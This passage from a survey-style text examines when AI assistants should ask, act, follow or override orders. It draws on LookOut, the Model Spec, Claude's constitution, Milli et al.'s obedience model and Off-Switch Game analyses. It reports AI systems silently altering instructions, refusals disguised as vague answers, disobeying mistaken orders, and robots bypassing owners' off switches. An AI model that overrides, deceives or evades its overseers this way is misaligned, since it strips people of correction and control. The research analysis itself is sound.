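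Looking at one decision at a time also undervalues some questions. Suppose the user will get five similar messages and wants either all the appointments or none. Asking once now has a penalty of 2 and could gain 50, so it is worthwhile when p is above 0.04. The threshold for acting stays at 0.9 if she would object to the first unwanted appointment and so prevent the other four. A good strategy in an assistance game accounts for this later value automatically. But that value depends on her preference staying the same across messages, which one answer cannot establish.

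### LookOut, Lumière and the Office Assistant

Horvitz built these ideas into LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email and calendar software, Outlook. The developers trained a text classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. For each message the user opened, the classifier estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked her, or filled in an appointment for her to edit.

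In one of LookOut's modes, an animated character asked the user questions aloud. If the user did not reply, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. How long it waited depended on how likely it was that the user wanted help. LookOut also waited before offering anything. Horvitz's team had measured how long people read a message before opening the calendar themselves, and found that they took longer over longer messages.

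LookOut could do part of a job when it was unsure of the rest. If it could not tell which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. Suppose opening the week has a value of 6 for a user who wants an appointment and -1 for one who doesn't. With the other numbers unchanged, opening the week is the best choice when p is between about 0.14 and 0.33, where LookOut would otherwise stay silent or ask.

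Users could set the value of each outcome, or just the two thresholds for asking and acting. Horvitz notes that choosing the thresholds implies a view about the values. If a user tells the program to ask when the probability that she wants help is above 0.2, and to act when it is above 0.9, her choice implies that wanted help is five times as good as a question is bad, and that unwanted help is ten times as bad as a question.

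LookOut followed an earlier Microsoft project, which Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (1998) describe in *The Lumière Project*. The researchers began in 1993 by studying how well human experts could guess what a user needed. They asked people to do tasks in Excel and told them an experimental help system would be watching. In fact, experts who didn't know the tasks watched a copy of the screen in another room and typed the advice.

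The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but they were usually unsure. Bad advice caused problems because people took it seriously, even though they knew the system was experimental. Some people began trying out the features an expert had mentioned, and the expert took this as a sign of having guessed right and gave more of the same advice. The experts learned to hold back, to use phrases such as "if you are trying to do x", and to give advice in small steps. An assistant that learns from behavior can also mistake the effects of its own suggestions for evidence that it guessed right.

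The team's prototype for Excel considered about 40 problems that a user might have. Its evidence included the user searching through several menus, pausing after a burst of activity, and undoing a recent command. The prototype estimated what help she needed and, separately, how likely she was to want help now. When that likelihood passed a threshold, a small window offered advice. She could raise or lower the threshold with a "volume control" in the window, and if she ignored the window, it closed with a short apology.

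Microsoft used this research to build the Office Assistant in Office 97, best known for its paperclip character Clippy, but left out the part that decided when to interrupt. The product could infer thousands of possible goals, but it used those inferences only when the user asked for help. According to Horvitz in *Lumiere Project*, the Office team used relatively simple rules to make the character offer unrequested tips. When the researchers heard about this plan, they worried that the tips would distract people. The released version did not weigh the value of an interruption, so Clippy's reputation for interrupting is poor evidence against doing so.

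### Asking and offering in language-model assistants

A language model can ask about almost anything, but it first has to notice that something is missing. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) tested coding agents on real software problems with some details removed. A simulated user had the full description and could answer questions. Interacting with this user improved the agents' performance by up to 74% compared with working from the incomplete description alone. But the models had trouble telling incomplete descriptions from complete ones, and tended not to ask questions unless encouraged to.

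In Horvitz's terms, the answers were valuable, but the agents were bad at estimating when they needed them. The simulated user answered every question without tiring, so the 74% reflects the benefit of asking but not the burden of questions on a real user. The models are also old, though AM-Bench and *Coding Agents Are Guessing* found related problems in newer ones.

Unrequested help is harder to test with simulated users because its main drawback is distraction. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025) had 18 people program with three versions of an assistant. The first responded only to prompts. The second also offered help unprompted, based on the task and the programmer's activity in the editor. The third did the same, but also showed where it was working and kept its messages connected to the relevant code.

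People worked more efficiently with the assistants that offered help, but the offers disrupted their work. The third version reduced the disruption and made people more aware of what the assistant was doing. The researchers also found trade-offs in people's sense of control, their sense of ownership of the code, and their understanding of it. A decision rule that counts only time saved and lost would miss these. Someone who accepts a correct suggestion she doesn't understand saves time now but may struggle to fix the code when it breaks.

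In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) followed 15 professional developers for five days of normal work. An assistant in their programming software made 229 unrequested suggestions about code quality. The developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came at a natural break, such as just after committing changes. They dismissed 62% of those that came mid-task, such as after declining an edit. They took about 45 seconds to interpret a well-timed suggestion, compared with 101 seconds for one they had requested.

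These suggestions were offers rather than completed actions, so the threshold for asking applies. If an interruption does 2 units of harm and good advice brings 10 units of benefit, as in the example, both kinds of suggestion were worth making. If the harm is 5 units, an offer needs a 50% chance of being welcome. Suggestions made at breaks were welcome just often enough, but those made in the middle of a task were welcome at most 38% of the time, which is below the threshold.

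Timing may explain only part of the difference. Someone who has just declined an edit has already shown that she does not want the assistant's help with that code, while someone who has just committed her changes may welcome a review. The study also had few participants, and people can engage with a suggestion without benefiting from it. Still, the pattern fits the assumption behind LookOut in the 1990s that even good help can be worse than none if it comes at the wrong moment.

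### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The companies behind today's most widely used assistants publish documents that describe how a model should weigh a request against what the person probably wants. They do not publish utilities or thresholds, and they leave much of the weighing to the model.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company's announcement, explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The first of the Spec's five main values is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation. The Spec treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of that intent. This is close to the idea of an inferring assistant.

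In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI warns that a model that follows instructions only literally "fails to use its capabilities where they are most needed", in cases that people did not fully anticipate. It also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgment with its own.

The Spec lets inference affect what the model says more than what it does. For example, if a user asks GPT to send an angry email that she might later regret, GPT may point this out and help her think it over. It may not treat its prediction that she will change her mind as if she already had. Mowshowitz reads the document as saying that the model should warn people who are about to do something foolish, then let them do it. He adds that GPT should check with a person who might not endorse her own request on reflection,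 or who might want to know about a new opportunity. If a request is ambiguous, GPT should try to cover the possible meanings.

The Spec also has a new section on context, such as earlier conversations, stored memories and files. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, highlights the rule that preferences inferred from context must never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. OpenAI's own rules rank highest, followed by instructions from developers who build products on the model, then those from users. If a user has always booked aisle seats and now asks for a window seat, GPT should book the window seat.

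The Spec differs here from the inferring assistants in the earlier sections, for which enough evidence of other kinds can outweigh any order. Under OpenAI's rule, GPT can use such evidence to interpret an order, fill in what it leaves out or decide whether to question it, but the evidence does not allow GPT to do something else. The wording seems to leave one exception, in which an inference about what a developer wants could count against a user's explicit request, because the user ranks below the developer.

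Cornelißen describes two more rules that limit inference. GPT should not treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one, and it should keep what the user said separate from what it concluded. Under the first rule, GPT can reuse answers less often, but it makes fewer wrong assumptions later.

When an action could have serious consequences or its purpose is unclear, GPT should state its assumption or ask. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent pays invoices automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. Horvitz's rule gives the same result, because changed details make it less likely that the user would want the payment made, and money sent to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. If the harm from a wrong payment were 200 instead of 20, the agent would ask even if 95% of such changes were genuine.

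Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Claude's Constitution* (2026) in January. The company uses the document in training and calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude. *Claude's Constitution* distinguishes what a person is asking for now from their deeper aims and unstated standards, and says Claude should interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally". Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview and care about their well-being, including in the long term. In Gabriel's terms, Claude should consider instructions, intentions and interests together.

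Claude may therefore use what it infers to choose between readings of a request and to meet unstated standards. If it is unwilling to do all of a task, it may help with part of it or suggest a safer way to reach the same goal. It should not do a different task unless the person asks it to, and it should not hand over a weakened version while pretending to have done its best. Models do not always follow these rules. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models clear and lawful business tasks, and two Claude models silently altered the instructions far more often than the others did.

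When Claude works on a long task by itself, stopping to wait for a person can waste a lot of time. Anthropic suggests that Claude find a way to ask while it keeps working, or make choices that are clear and easy to reverse. Claude should take special care before a potentially destructive action, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

Each piece of this advice corresponds to a quantity in Horvitz's rule. Continuing to work while waiting for an answer lowers the penalty for asking. If that penalty falls from 2 to 0.5 in the original example, the assistant asks over a wider range, from p = 0.05 to p = 0.975. Reversible choices lower the threshold for acting because a wrong guess does less harm, while destructive choices raise it.

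The two documents mostly agree on how to handle ordinary requests, but they guide the model differently. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules for action, and the constitution as more concerned with Claude's character and virtue. It is easier to tell whether a model has broken OpenAI's rule that an inferred preference never overrides an instruction. Anthropic's list of considerations can adapt to more situations, but careful readers could disagree about which consideration should take priority.

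A clear rule does not settle every case either. The woman who told her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food, and later ordered some, gave two explicit instructions. A ban on overriding instructions with inferred preferences does not determine which one the assistant should follow. Mowshowitz complains that several principles already support the same answer in many of the Spec's new examples, so the examples teach little about cases where the principles conflict. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI also acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

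## When following an order serves the person worse

OpenAI's rule that an inferred preference never overrides an instruction makes an assistant serve the person worse whenever the instruction is a mistake. Milli and colleagues worked out how much worse, and when following the instruction is still the better choice.

### Obedience and autonomy advantage

The paper's model is the POMDP described earlier, in which a noisily rational person gives an order at each step and the robot may do something else. Most of the paper uses a simplified version in which the robot's choice in one round has no effect on the next, so the robot never has to act just to learn something.

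The paper measures two things. *Obedience* is the probability that the robot carries out the order. *Autonomy advantage*, written Δ, is how much more reward the robot expects to produce than it would by complying:

Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)].

A blindly obedient robot has an obedience of 1 and an advantage of zero, so a robot can have a positive advantage only if it sometimes disobeys.

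Suppose a robot can take one of two actions. The first suits goal 1 and the second suits goal 2. The right action is worth 1 to the person and the wrong one nothing. From her past behavior, the robot gives goal 1 a probability of 0.9. She then orders the second action, and people give the wrong order 20% of the time. Bayes' rule gives

P(goal 1 | order) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

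Disobeying has an expected value of 0.69 and obeying 0.31, so the robot disobeys. It will be wrong nearly a third of the times it does this.

The robot would also have taken the first action if she had ordered it, so her order makes no difference in this round. The robot does the right thing 90% of the time, while an obedient robot does it 80% of the time. Its autonomy advantage is 0.1 and its obedience is 0.74.

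If the robot had started with no idea which goal she had, the probability of goal 1 would have been only 0.2 after the same order, and the robot would have obeyed. When both actions are worth the same, the robot disobeys only if its confidence about her goal before the order was higher than the reliability of her orders, which is 80% in this example.

The stakes also matter. If the second action is worth 3 when it is right, obeying has an expected value of 3 × 0.31, or about 0.92, and the robot obeys even though it still thinks she probably misspoke. This calculation holds her error rate at 20%. Under noisy rationality, she would make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which would strengthen the case for obeying.

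### Why disobedience pays when the model is right

Milli and colleagues first assume that the robot's prior and human model are correct. The best possible robot takes the action that is best for the posterior average of θ, as the paperclip robot did. This robot never does worse in expectation than a blindly obedient one. It can always obey, and it has already counted the order as evidence, so it disobeys only when it expects another action to be better.

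They also proved that the best robot always obeys if, and only if, the person is perfectly rational. If she never makes mistakes, her order rules out every θ for which another action would have been better, so the robot has no reason to do anything else. If she does make mistakes, a robot that keeps watching her will eventually learn θ well enough to recognize them, as long as its prior gave the true θ some probability.

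In the long run, the robot takes the best action every time, and its advantage is how much better that action is than what she tends to order. The more mistakes she makes, the larger this advantage is. But her mistakes also make her orders weaker evidence, so the robot takes longer to reach the full advantage.

As an invented example, suppose a robot again chooses between the two actions, with equal stakes and a goal that stays the same. The most it can gain per round over obeying is 0.05 with a person who gives the right order 95% of the time, and 0.4 with one who is right 60% of the time. Starting from even odds, the robot needs about two orders to be 99% sure of the first person's goal and about 60 to be that sure of the second's.

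The paper's simulations show the same pattern. Each round offered 10 actions described by 10 features, with the features and θ drawn at random and β set to 2. The robot earned more than a blindly obedient one, and its advantage approached the maximum possible. It obeyed less often as it learned the person's preferences, until it followed only the orders that were best.

### What happens when the model is wrong

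Milli and colleagues then gave the robot the wrong list of features. When the list included irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient than with the right list, and it still reached the full advantage eventually. When features were missing, it was less obedient than it should have been, and the person could end up worse off than with a robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues call this "rebellion regret".

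Suppose a robot can bring a woman no coffee, one cup or two, and the only feature it considers is the number of cups. Two cups are best if she likes coffee, and none is best if she dislikes it. Because the robot has no feature for how well she will sleep, no value of θ makes one cup the best choice, so it cannot recognize an order for one cup as the right order.

An unnecessary feature makes the robot more likely to obey, because it gives the robot one more way to explain an order as correct. After enough orders, the robot learns to give the feature no weight. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

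They also tested what happens when the robot is wrong about β, the noise level. The result depends on how the robot estimates θ. A *maximum-likelihood* robot ignores the prior and picks the θ that makes the orders it has seen most probable. Its actions do not depend on the β it assumes because, as in the kettle example, it can infer only the ratio of value to noise from the person's choices. A wrong β therefore changes every estimated weight by the same factor, and the same action is still best.

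The robot that is optimal with a correct model is not protected against a wrong value of β, because β determines how much weight it gives the orders relative to its prior, as in the first key example. The maximum-likelihood robot is protected, but only against assuming the wrong amount of random error. It can still go wrong if a person makes the same mistake every time, because no value of β describes her.

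A maximum-likelihood robot also follows almost any first order. Suppose the ordered action is the best one for some θ. Someone with ten times that θ cares ten times as much about the difference between this action and the others, so she would give this order almost every time. Larger weights therefore make the order more probable, and the robot picks an estimate under which the order is correct. (Since larger weights always fit slightly better, the designer has to cap their size.) The robot refuses a first order only if no θ makes the action best, as with the single cup of coffee. A robot with a strong prior, by contrast, can refuse its first order even if some θ makes the action best.

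### A trial period of obedience

Milli and colleagues use this property to test whether the robot's model is adequate. During a trial period, which lasted ten rounds in their simulations, the robot obeys every order. It also calculates whether it would have obeyed each order if that order had been the first it received. If its features are adequate, it should have obeyed nearly every time. If it would have obeyed only seven of the ten, its list of features is probably incomplete, so it keeps obeying after the trial. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimate of θ.

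With features missing, this robot did better than an ordinary maximum-likelihood robot. With nothing missing, it did just as well.

Ten rounds can reveal only the omissions that affect those ten orders. A robot that spends its trial in a home without pets cannot discover that it lacks a feature for a cat's safety. The robot with Alice's reward function had the same problem with lava. Milli and colleagues also found no equally simple test for a robot that uses a prior.

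They conclude that designers should eventually build robots that decide for themselves when to obey, but that robots should lean toward obedience until their models improve. The same problem is more serious when the order is to shut down. Ryan Carey has criticized the theory of shutdown, arguing that a robot with a faulty model may ignore the order.

### Refusing because of danger

In Milli and colleagues' model, the robot disobeys because it infers that the person has misstated what she wants. A guide dog has no doubt that its owner wants to cross the road, but it disobeys because it can see a car that she cannot.

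*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models this kind of refusal. A leader proposes each step, and a follower allows or blocks it. The leader can tell which steps lead straight to her goal, but only the follower can tell which steps are harmful. The follower gains a point for blocking a harmful step and loses one for blocking any other. If a safe route exists, the leader reaches her goal when both players use their best strategies, even though the follower earns nothing for getting her there.

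Hornig and Mirsky point out a flaw in the scoring. In places with no route to the goal, the follower can keep blocking harmful steps and collecting points forever. They call such a place a *safety trap*. The follower has an incentive to be in one, and only the leader's persistence in heading for the goal keeps the pair out. A robot that shares the person's reward has no such incentive, because it gains nothing from the act of refusing. The game also assumes that the dangers never change and that the follower is never wrong about them.

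*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a machine should always give its reason for refusing, and that the reason should determine whether the user can overrule it.

| Reason for refusing | Example | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | There is no food for a sandwich | No |
| Danger to the user | A surgeon chooses a risky method | Yes |
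| Danger to others | Workers are standing nearby | No |
| Damage to the machine | A passenger tells a taxi to drive off-road | In an emergency |
| Breaking a law or moral rule | A passenger demands an illegal U-turn | Yes, if she accepts liability |
| Inefficiency | Another robot is due to clean the spill | In an emergency |

The user can overrule a refusal meant to protect her because she can accept a risk to herself, but she cannot accept one on behalf of the workers nearby. Slavkovik and colleagues do not apply this principle consistently. In another of their examples, a robot refuses to send phishing emails because it would be immoral. Under their table, the user could overrule it, though the people who receive the emails have not agreed to anything. They also write that the owner of a robot guide dog should not be able to force it into the path of a car, even though she is the one in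 danger. One defense is that she has not accepted the risk if she doesn't know about the car.

### How people judge refusals

People strongly approve of refusals when an order is plainly dangerous. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) introduced the Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark, a simulation for training and testing robots that can refuse. To set it up, they asked 54 people to judge a robot's response to ten risky requests, such as a supervisor's order to carry a crate that is too heavy for it. On a seven-point scale, people rated their trust in the robot at 2.84 when it complied, 6.11 when it refused and expressed concern about harm, and 6.20 when it refused and offered a safer alternative.

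All ten requests were clearly risky, so the study did not test how people react when a robot refuses a reasonable order. It also did not include a refusal that offered neither an explanation nor an alternative. Most of the raters were between 18 and 24 and lived in Ukraine.

In the simulation, Kuzmenko and Shvai compared four trained robots. With the kinds of people they had trained on, the robots refused 14 to 17 times per episode, and no more than 2% of risky orders led to harm. With unfamiliar people and noisier information, refusals rose to between 26 and 31 per episode, but the share of risky orders that led to harm also rose, to between 8% and 11%. When the researchers removed one robot's ability to ask questions and suggest alternatives, harm rose from 1.7% to 5.0% under familiar conditions, and its refusals matched the real risks much less closely.

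People are much less willing to let a robot refuse an order for the user's own good. Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016) discussed this with 122 older people, relatives and professional carers in 21 focus groups, and reported the results in *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey a command?* They described Marie, who is 78 and has leg ulcers that would heal faster if she walked more. She sends her robot to the kitchen for drinks, though a nurse has suggested that she walk there with it.

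Most of the older participants thought Marie should stay in control, even if she made bad decisions. Some relatives and carers made an exception for people with cognitive impairments, and some carers made one for safety. Others felt Marie should cooperate with the robot because she had presumably agreed to have it. Several pointed out that refusing to bring her water, though meant to improve her health, might leave her dehydrated.

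People's answers also depend on who owns the robot. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a poll with 325 responses. One question concerned Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who cannot fetch things for herself and whose doctor has told her to stop drinking. More than three quarters of respondents said the robot should bring her a drink at least sometimes if she owned it, but fewer than half said so if someone else owned it. Yet when asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents were evenly split.

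Two sets of experiments involved a patient who refuses medication. Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, had 524 people read about a nurse, either human or robot, caring for a mentally competent patient who finds her medicine unpleasant. The nurse explains why the medicine matters, then either respects the patient's decision or insists that she take it. On a seven-point scale, people rated the robot's behavior as more acceptable when it respected her decision (5.07) than when it insisted (4.54). But they judged the nurses who insisted, human and robot together, to be slightly more competent and trustworthy, so a designer who measured only trust would conclude that robots should insist.

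*Moral psychology of nursing robots*, by Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, describes four experiments in which a doctor orders a nurse to medicate an unwilling patient by force. The 2,150 participants generally approved more of nurses who disobeyed, and they judged a robot that used force more harshly than a human who did. They favored disobeying the doctor because it protected the patient's own decision, and Bedaf's older participants wanted the robot to obey for the same reason.

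Most of these studies asked people to judge how a robot treated someone else. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead put 480 people in the position of the user and gave each a harmless or malicious reason for asking a chatbot a question. They preferred full answers whatever their reason. When the chatbot withheld an answer, a vague and general reply caused less than half the negative reaction that a flat refusal did.

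This is a poor argument for vague replies. Zheng and colleagues designed them to look cooperative without indicating that anything was missing. Anthropic forbids something close to this when it tells Claude not to pass off a weakened answer as its best. A user who doesn't notice a refusal can't object to it or look for help elsewhere.

### The value of deciding for oneself

The focus groups raise an objection to the whole idea of autonomy advantage. Marie may want to decide for herself when she walks, regardless of what is best for her leg. *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users* applies Gerald Dworkin's definition of paternalism to a care robot. That definition covers interference for the sake of a person's values as well as her welfare, so a robot can be paternalistic even if it is right about what she wants.

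People's sense of control depends on more than how much a robot does by itself. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 young adults to imagine using four household robots. Involving a third party, such as the manufacturer or a remote operator, reduced their sense of control more than letting the robot act by itself did. A robot that worked on its own but learned from the user's demonstrations preserved much of that sense. This is encouraging for assistants that infer what people want, but the user could take over this robot whenever she disliked what it was doing. Participants wanted more control over risky tasks, such as making a snack for a child with allergies.

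Milli and colleagues' reward function cannot represent Marie's wish to decide for herself, because it depends on the situation and the robot's action but not on the order. If she ends up with tea, the reward is the same whether she asked for tea or the robot overruled her request for coffee. Her wish is therefore a missing feature, the kind of error that makes a robot less obedient than it should be.

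The obvious remedy is to add a term for it:

R = θ · φ(s, a) + w × (1 if *a* is the action she ordered, otherwise 0).

Here *w* is the value she places on having her decision carried out. In the worked example, disobeying was worth 0.69 and obeying 0.31, so the robot now obeys if *w* is more than about 0.38.

However, the robot cannot learn *w* from her orders. If she expects it to obey, *w* adds the same amount to the value of every order she could give, so it cancels out of the noisy rationality formula. Someone who cares deeply about deciding therefore gives the same orders as someone who doesn't care at all. The robot has to look at other behavior, such as whether she gets angry when it overrules her even though the result was good, or insists on doing a job herself that it does better. Until it has such evidence, its obedience depends on the value of *w* that its designer assumed.

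Adding *w* also makes her right to decide depend on the stakes. If the stakes in the example were ten times higher, disobeying would gain 3.8, and a *w* of 1 would no longer protect her decision. Many liberal philosophers would reject this. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* sets out their view, which goes back to John Stuart Mill, that people are entitled to make bad decisions about their own lives as long as they do not harm others, and that only overriding moral reasons can justify stopping them. A designer who agrees could forbid the robot to overrule certain orders instead of giving them extra weight. OpenAI's rule works this way, and it gives up the autonomy advantage on those orders.

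A rule of always following orders would also apply to people who do not understand what they are ordering. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* distinguishes *soft paternalism*, which overrides someone whose information or capacity to decide is reduced, from *hard paternalism*, which overrides someone competent and informed. Refusing to let a child switch on manual driving is soft paternalism, while refusing to buy cigarettes for an adult who knows the risks is hard paternalism. Milli and colleagues' model does not separate the two, because it treats every order that serves the person badly as a random mistake.

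One respondent to the care-robot poll proposed, as a compromise, that the robot refuse once or twice and then obey. Milli and colleagues' robot cannot do this because it has to act on the first order. In the worked example, though, a robot could question any order for the second action and then do whatever she says next. If her second answer is also right 80% of the time, independently of the first, she gets the right action about 93% of the time, compared with 90% from a robot that overrules her. The robot also always follows her final answer. The extra question is worth asking if it lowers her utility by less than about 0.11.

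Asking a person to repeat an order doesn't help if she repeats her mistake. A guide dog's owner who orders it forward because she hasn't heard a car will give the same order again, unless she learns from the dog's refusal that the car is there.

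## Why uncertainty can make an assistant accept being switched off

If an assistant wrongly refuses an order, its owner can still switch it off, as long as it lets her. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason not to let her, even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues showed that this incentive can reverse when the machine is trying to serve a person and doesn't know exactly what she wants.

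### The game and its theorem

A robot is considering a single action, such as booking a hotel for its owner. The booking is worth U to her, which may be positive or negative. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability for each value it might take. The robot wants whatever is best for her, and it moves first. It has three options:

- book the hotel at once, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
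- tell her its plan and wait, so that she can either allow the booking (worth U) or switch the robot off (worth 0)

The first option covers any way of getting around her, including disabling the off switch.

Suppose that she is rational, so she allows the booking exactly when U is positive. Waiting then gives her U when the booking is good and 0 when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the other two options, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the booking could be either good or bad. The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

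Δ = min{P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]}.

The two quantities are the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off and the harm it would risk by acting immediately.

Suppose the booking is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 7 − 3 = 4. Waiting has an expected value of 7, because she allows the good booking and stops the bad one. The difference of 3 is the expected harm she prevents.

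A robot that is 99% sure of the booking still has a reason to wait, since acting has an expected value of 9.8 and waiting 9.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a theorem in decision theory, under which free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Here, the robot learns from her choice whether U is positive. Waiting is no longer better if asking her reduces the expected value by more than 0.1 at 99% confidence, or by more than 3 at 70%.

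The result also depends on why the robot gets switched off. In the example, a rational owner switches it off 30% of the time. If lightning did so instead, equally often, it would stop good and bad bookings alike, and waiting would be worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, which is less than acting at once. When the shutdown is random, the value of waiting is a weighted average of the values of acting and doing nothing, so it can never exceed the higher of the two. A robot that models its owner as a random part of its surroundings therefore has no reason to wait for her.

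In 2015, Nate Soares and three co-authors tried another approach, adjusting a robot's goals until it was indifferent to its off switch. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this produces at best a robot that doesn't care whether it disables the switch or switches itself off. By contrast, a robot that treats the switch as a source of information has a reason to leave it working.

### When the person makes mistakes

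Now suppose that the owner decides wrongly with probability *e*, whether the booking is good or bad. Waiting is worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e.

Acting is still worth 4, so the robot waits only if *e* is below 0.3, which is also its own chance of being wrong if it acts. With these payoffs, an assistant that favors acting defers exactly when the person's error rate is below its own. The robot in the previous section used the same comparison to decide whether to follow an ordinary order, but this robot has to choose before it hears her decision, because afterwards it may be switched off.

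The two error rates matter equally only because a good booking gains as much as a bad one loses. If a good booking gains G with probability *p* and a bad one loses L, a robot that favors acting waits when

e < (1 − p)L / (pG + (1 − p)L).

If the harm to her from a bad booking were only 1 instead of 10, the threshold would fall from 0.3 to about 0.04. She would then have little harm to prevent, and could easily do more by mistakenly blocking good bookings. If the harm were 20, the threshold would rise to 0.46.

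Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a noisily rational person, who allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

They also assume that the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting is then

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction).

In the first term, π′(U) is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises, so it measures how closely her decisions follow her interests. The second term is what the robot would lose if her corrections, meaning any decisions that go against its best guess, were random. The robot gains more from waiting when it is very uncertain and when her decisions follow her interests closely.

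With a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 9.2, as in the hotel example, waiting is worth 2.0 more than acting if she never makes mistakes, about 1.0 more if β is 5, and almost nothing more if β is 10.

A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool is at the other extreme. The car is nearly certain of what it should do (low σ), and the toddler is a very poor judge of its driving (high β). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the toddler an off switch. They add that this does not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the toddler's problem is limited reasoning.

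Given the formula, a designer might try to make a robot defer by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the robot gets a noisy signal of what a customer wants. The extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, because it proposed worse actions. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Usefulness fell more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from, which is discouraging for assistants that can do almost anything.

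### Trusting owners and cautious owners

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumptions about normal distributions and noisy rationality. Game theory deals with rational players, so the paper represents a person who makes mistakes as a rational player whose goals are drawn at random. With some probability she wants what is good for her, and otherwise she wants the exact opposite.

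The robot's choice then depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and how reliable the person is in each of those two cases. Waiting is worth

P(good) × P(she allows it | good) × average gain − P(bad) × P(she allows it | bad) × average loss.

(The theorem as printed has the wrong probability in the second term, but the last line of its proof has the right one.)

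Separating the two kinds of mistake shows which kind of supervision the robot will accept. Here are two invented owners for the hotel example, where acting at once is worth 4:

| Owner | Good bookings she blocks | Bad bookings she allows | Overall error rate | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 0% | 90% | 27% | 4.3 |
| Cautious | 50% | 0% | 35% | 3.5 |

The robot waits for the trusting owner, who stops only one bad booking in ten, but bypasses the cautious owner, who would stop every bad booking and also block some good ones. It estimates that most of its plans are good, and therefore that blocking good plans does more harm overall than allowing bad ones. If that estimate is right, bypassing the cautious owner is better for her on average. But if the robot overestimates its plans, it bypasses the one owner who would have stopped all the bad ones.

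In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that nobody wants the opposite of what is good for them. This objection matters less than it seems, because a person with only two options chooses the worse one whenever they make a mistake. Their stronger objection is that the robot in this model never learns what the person prefers.

In Benavoli and colleagues' version, the person first sends the robot a set of comparisons, such as which of two risottos with different amounts of butter she prefers. The robot estimates her tastes from these and then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues proved that if she makes mistakes, the robot defers only if it keeps track of its own uncertainty. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that kept only its best estimate of her tastes never deferred.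 They therefore warn against building assistants on models that give no measure of uncertainty, such as many ordinary neural networks.

A person can also look unreliable without making any mistakes. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the same researchers consider someone who has to choose between two options she can't rank. She may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes she can rank everything will mistake the reversal for an error, which gives it less reason to defer to her. Developers commonly train chatbots on comparisons that force people to pick an answer, so the data can contain reversals that look like errors but aren't.

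### When each knows something the other does not

In the original game, the person knows her own preferences and everything relevant that the robot knows. Real assistants often know things their users don't, such as the contents of a program the assistant has just written. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) gave each player some private information and found that the assistant might not wait for the person's decision, even if she is perfectly rational.

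In their main example, a user asks an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on one version, and only the assistant knows whether it is legacy code for 1.0 or modern code for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
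|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

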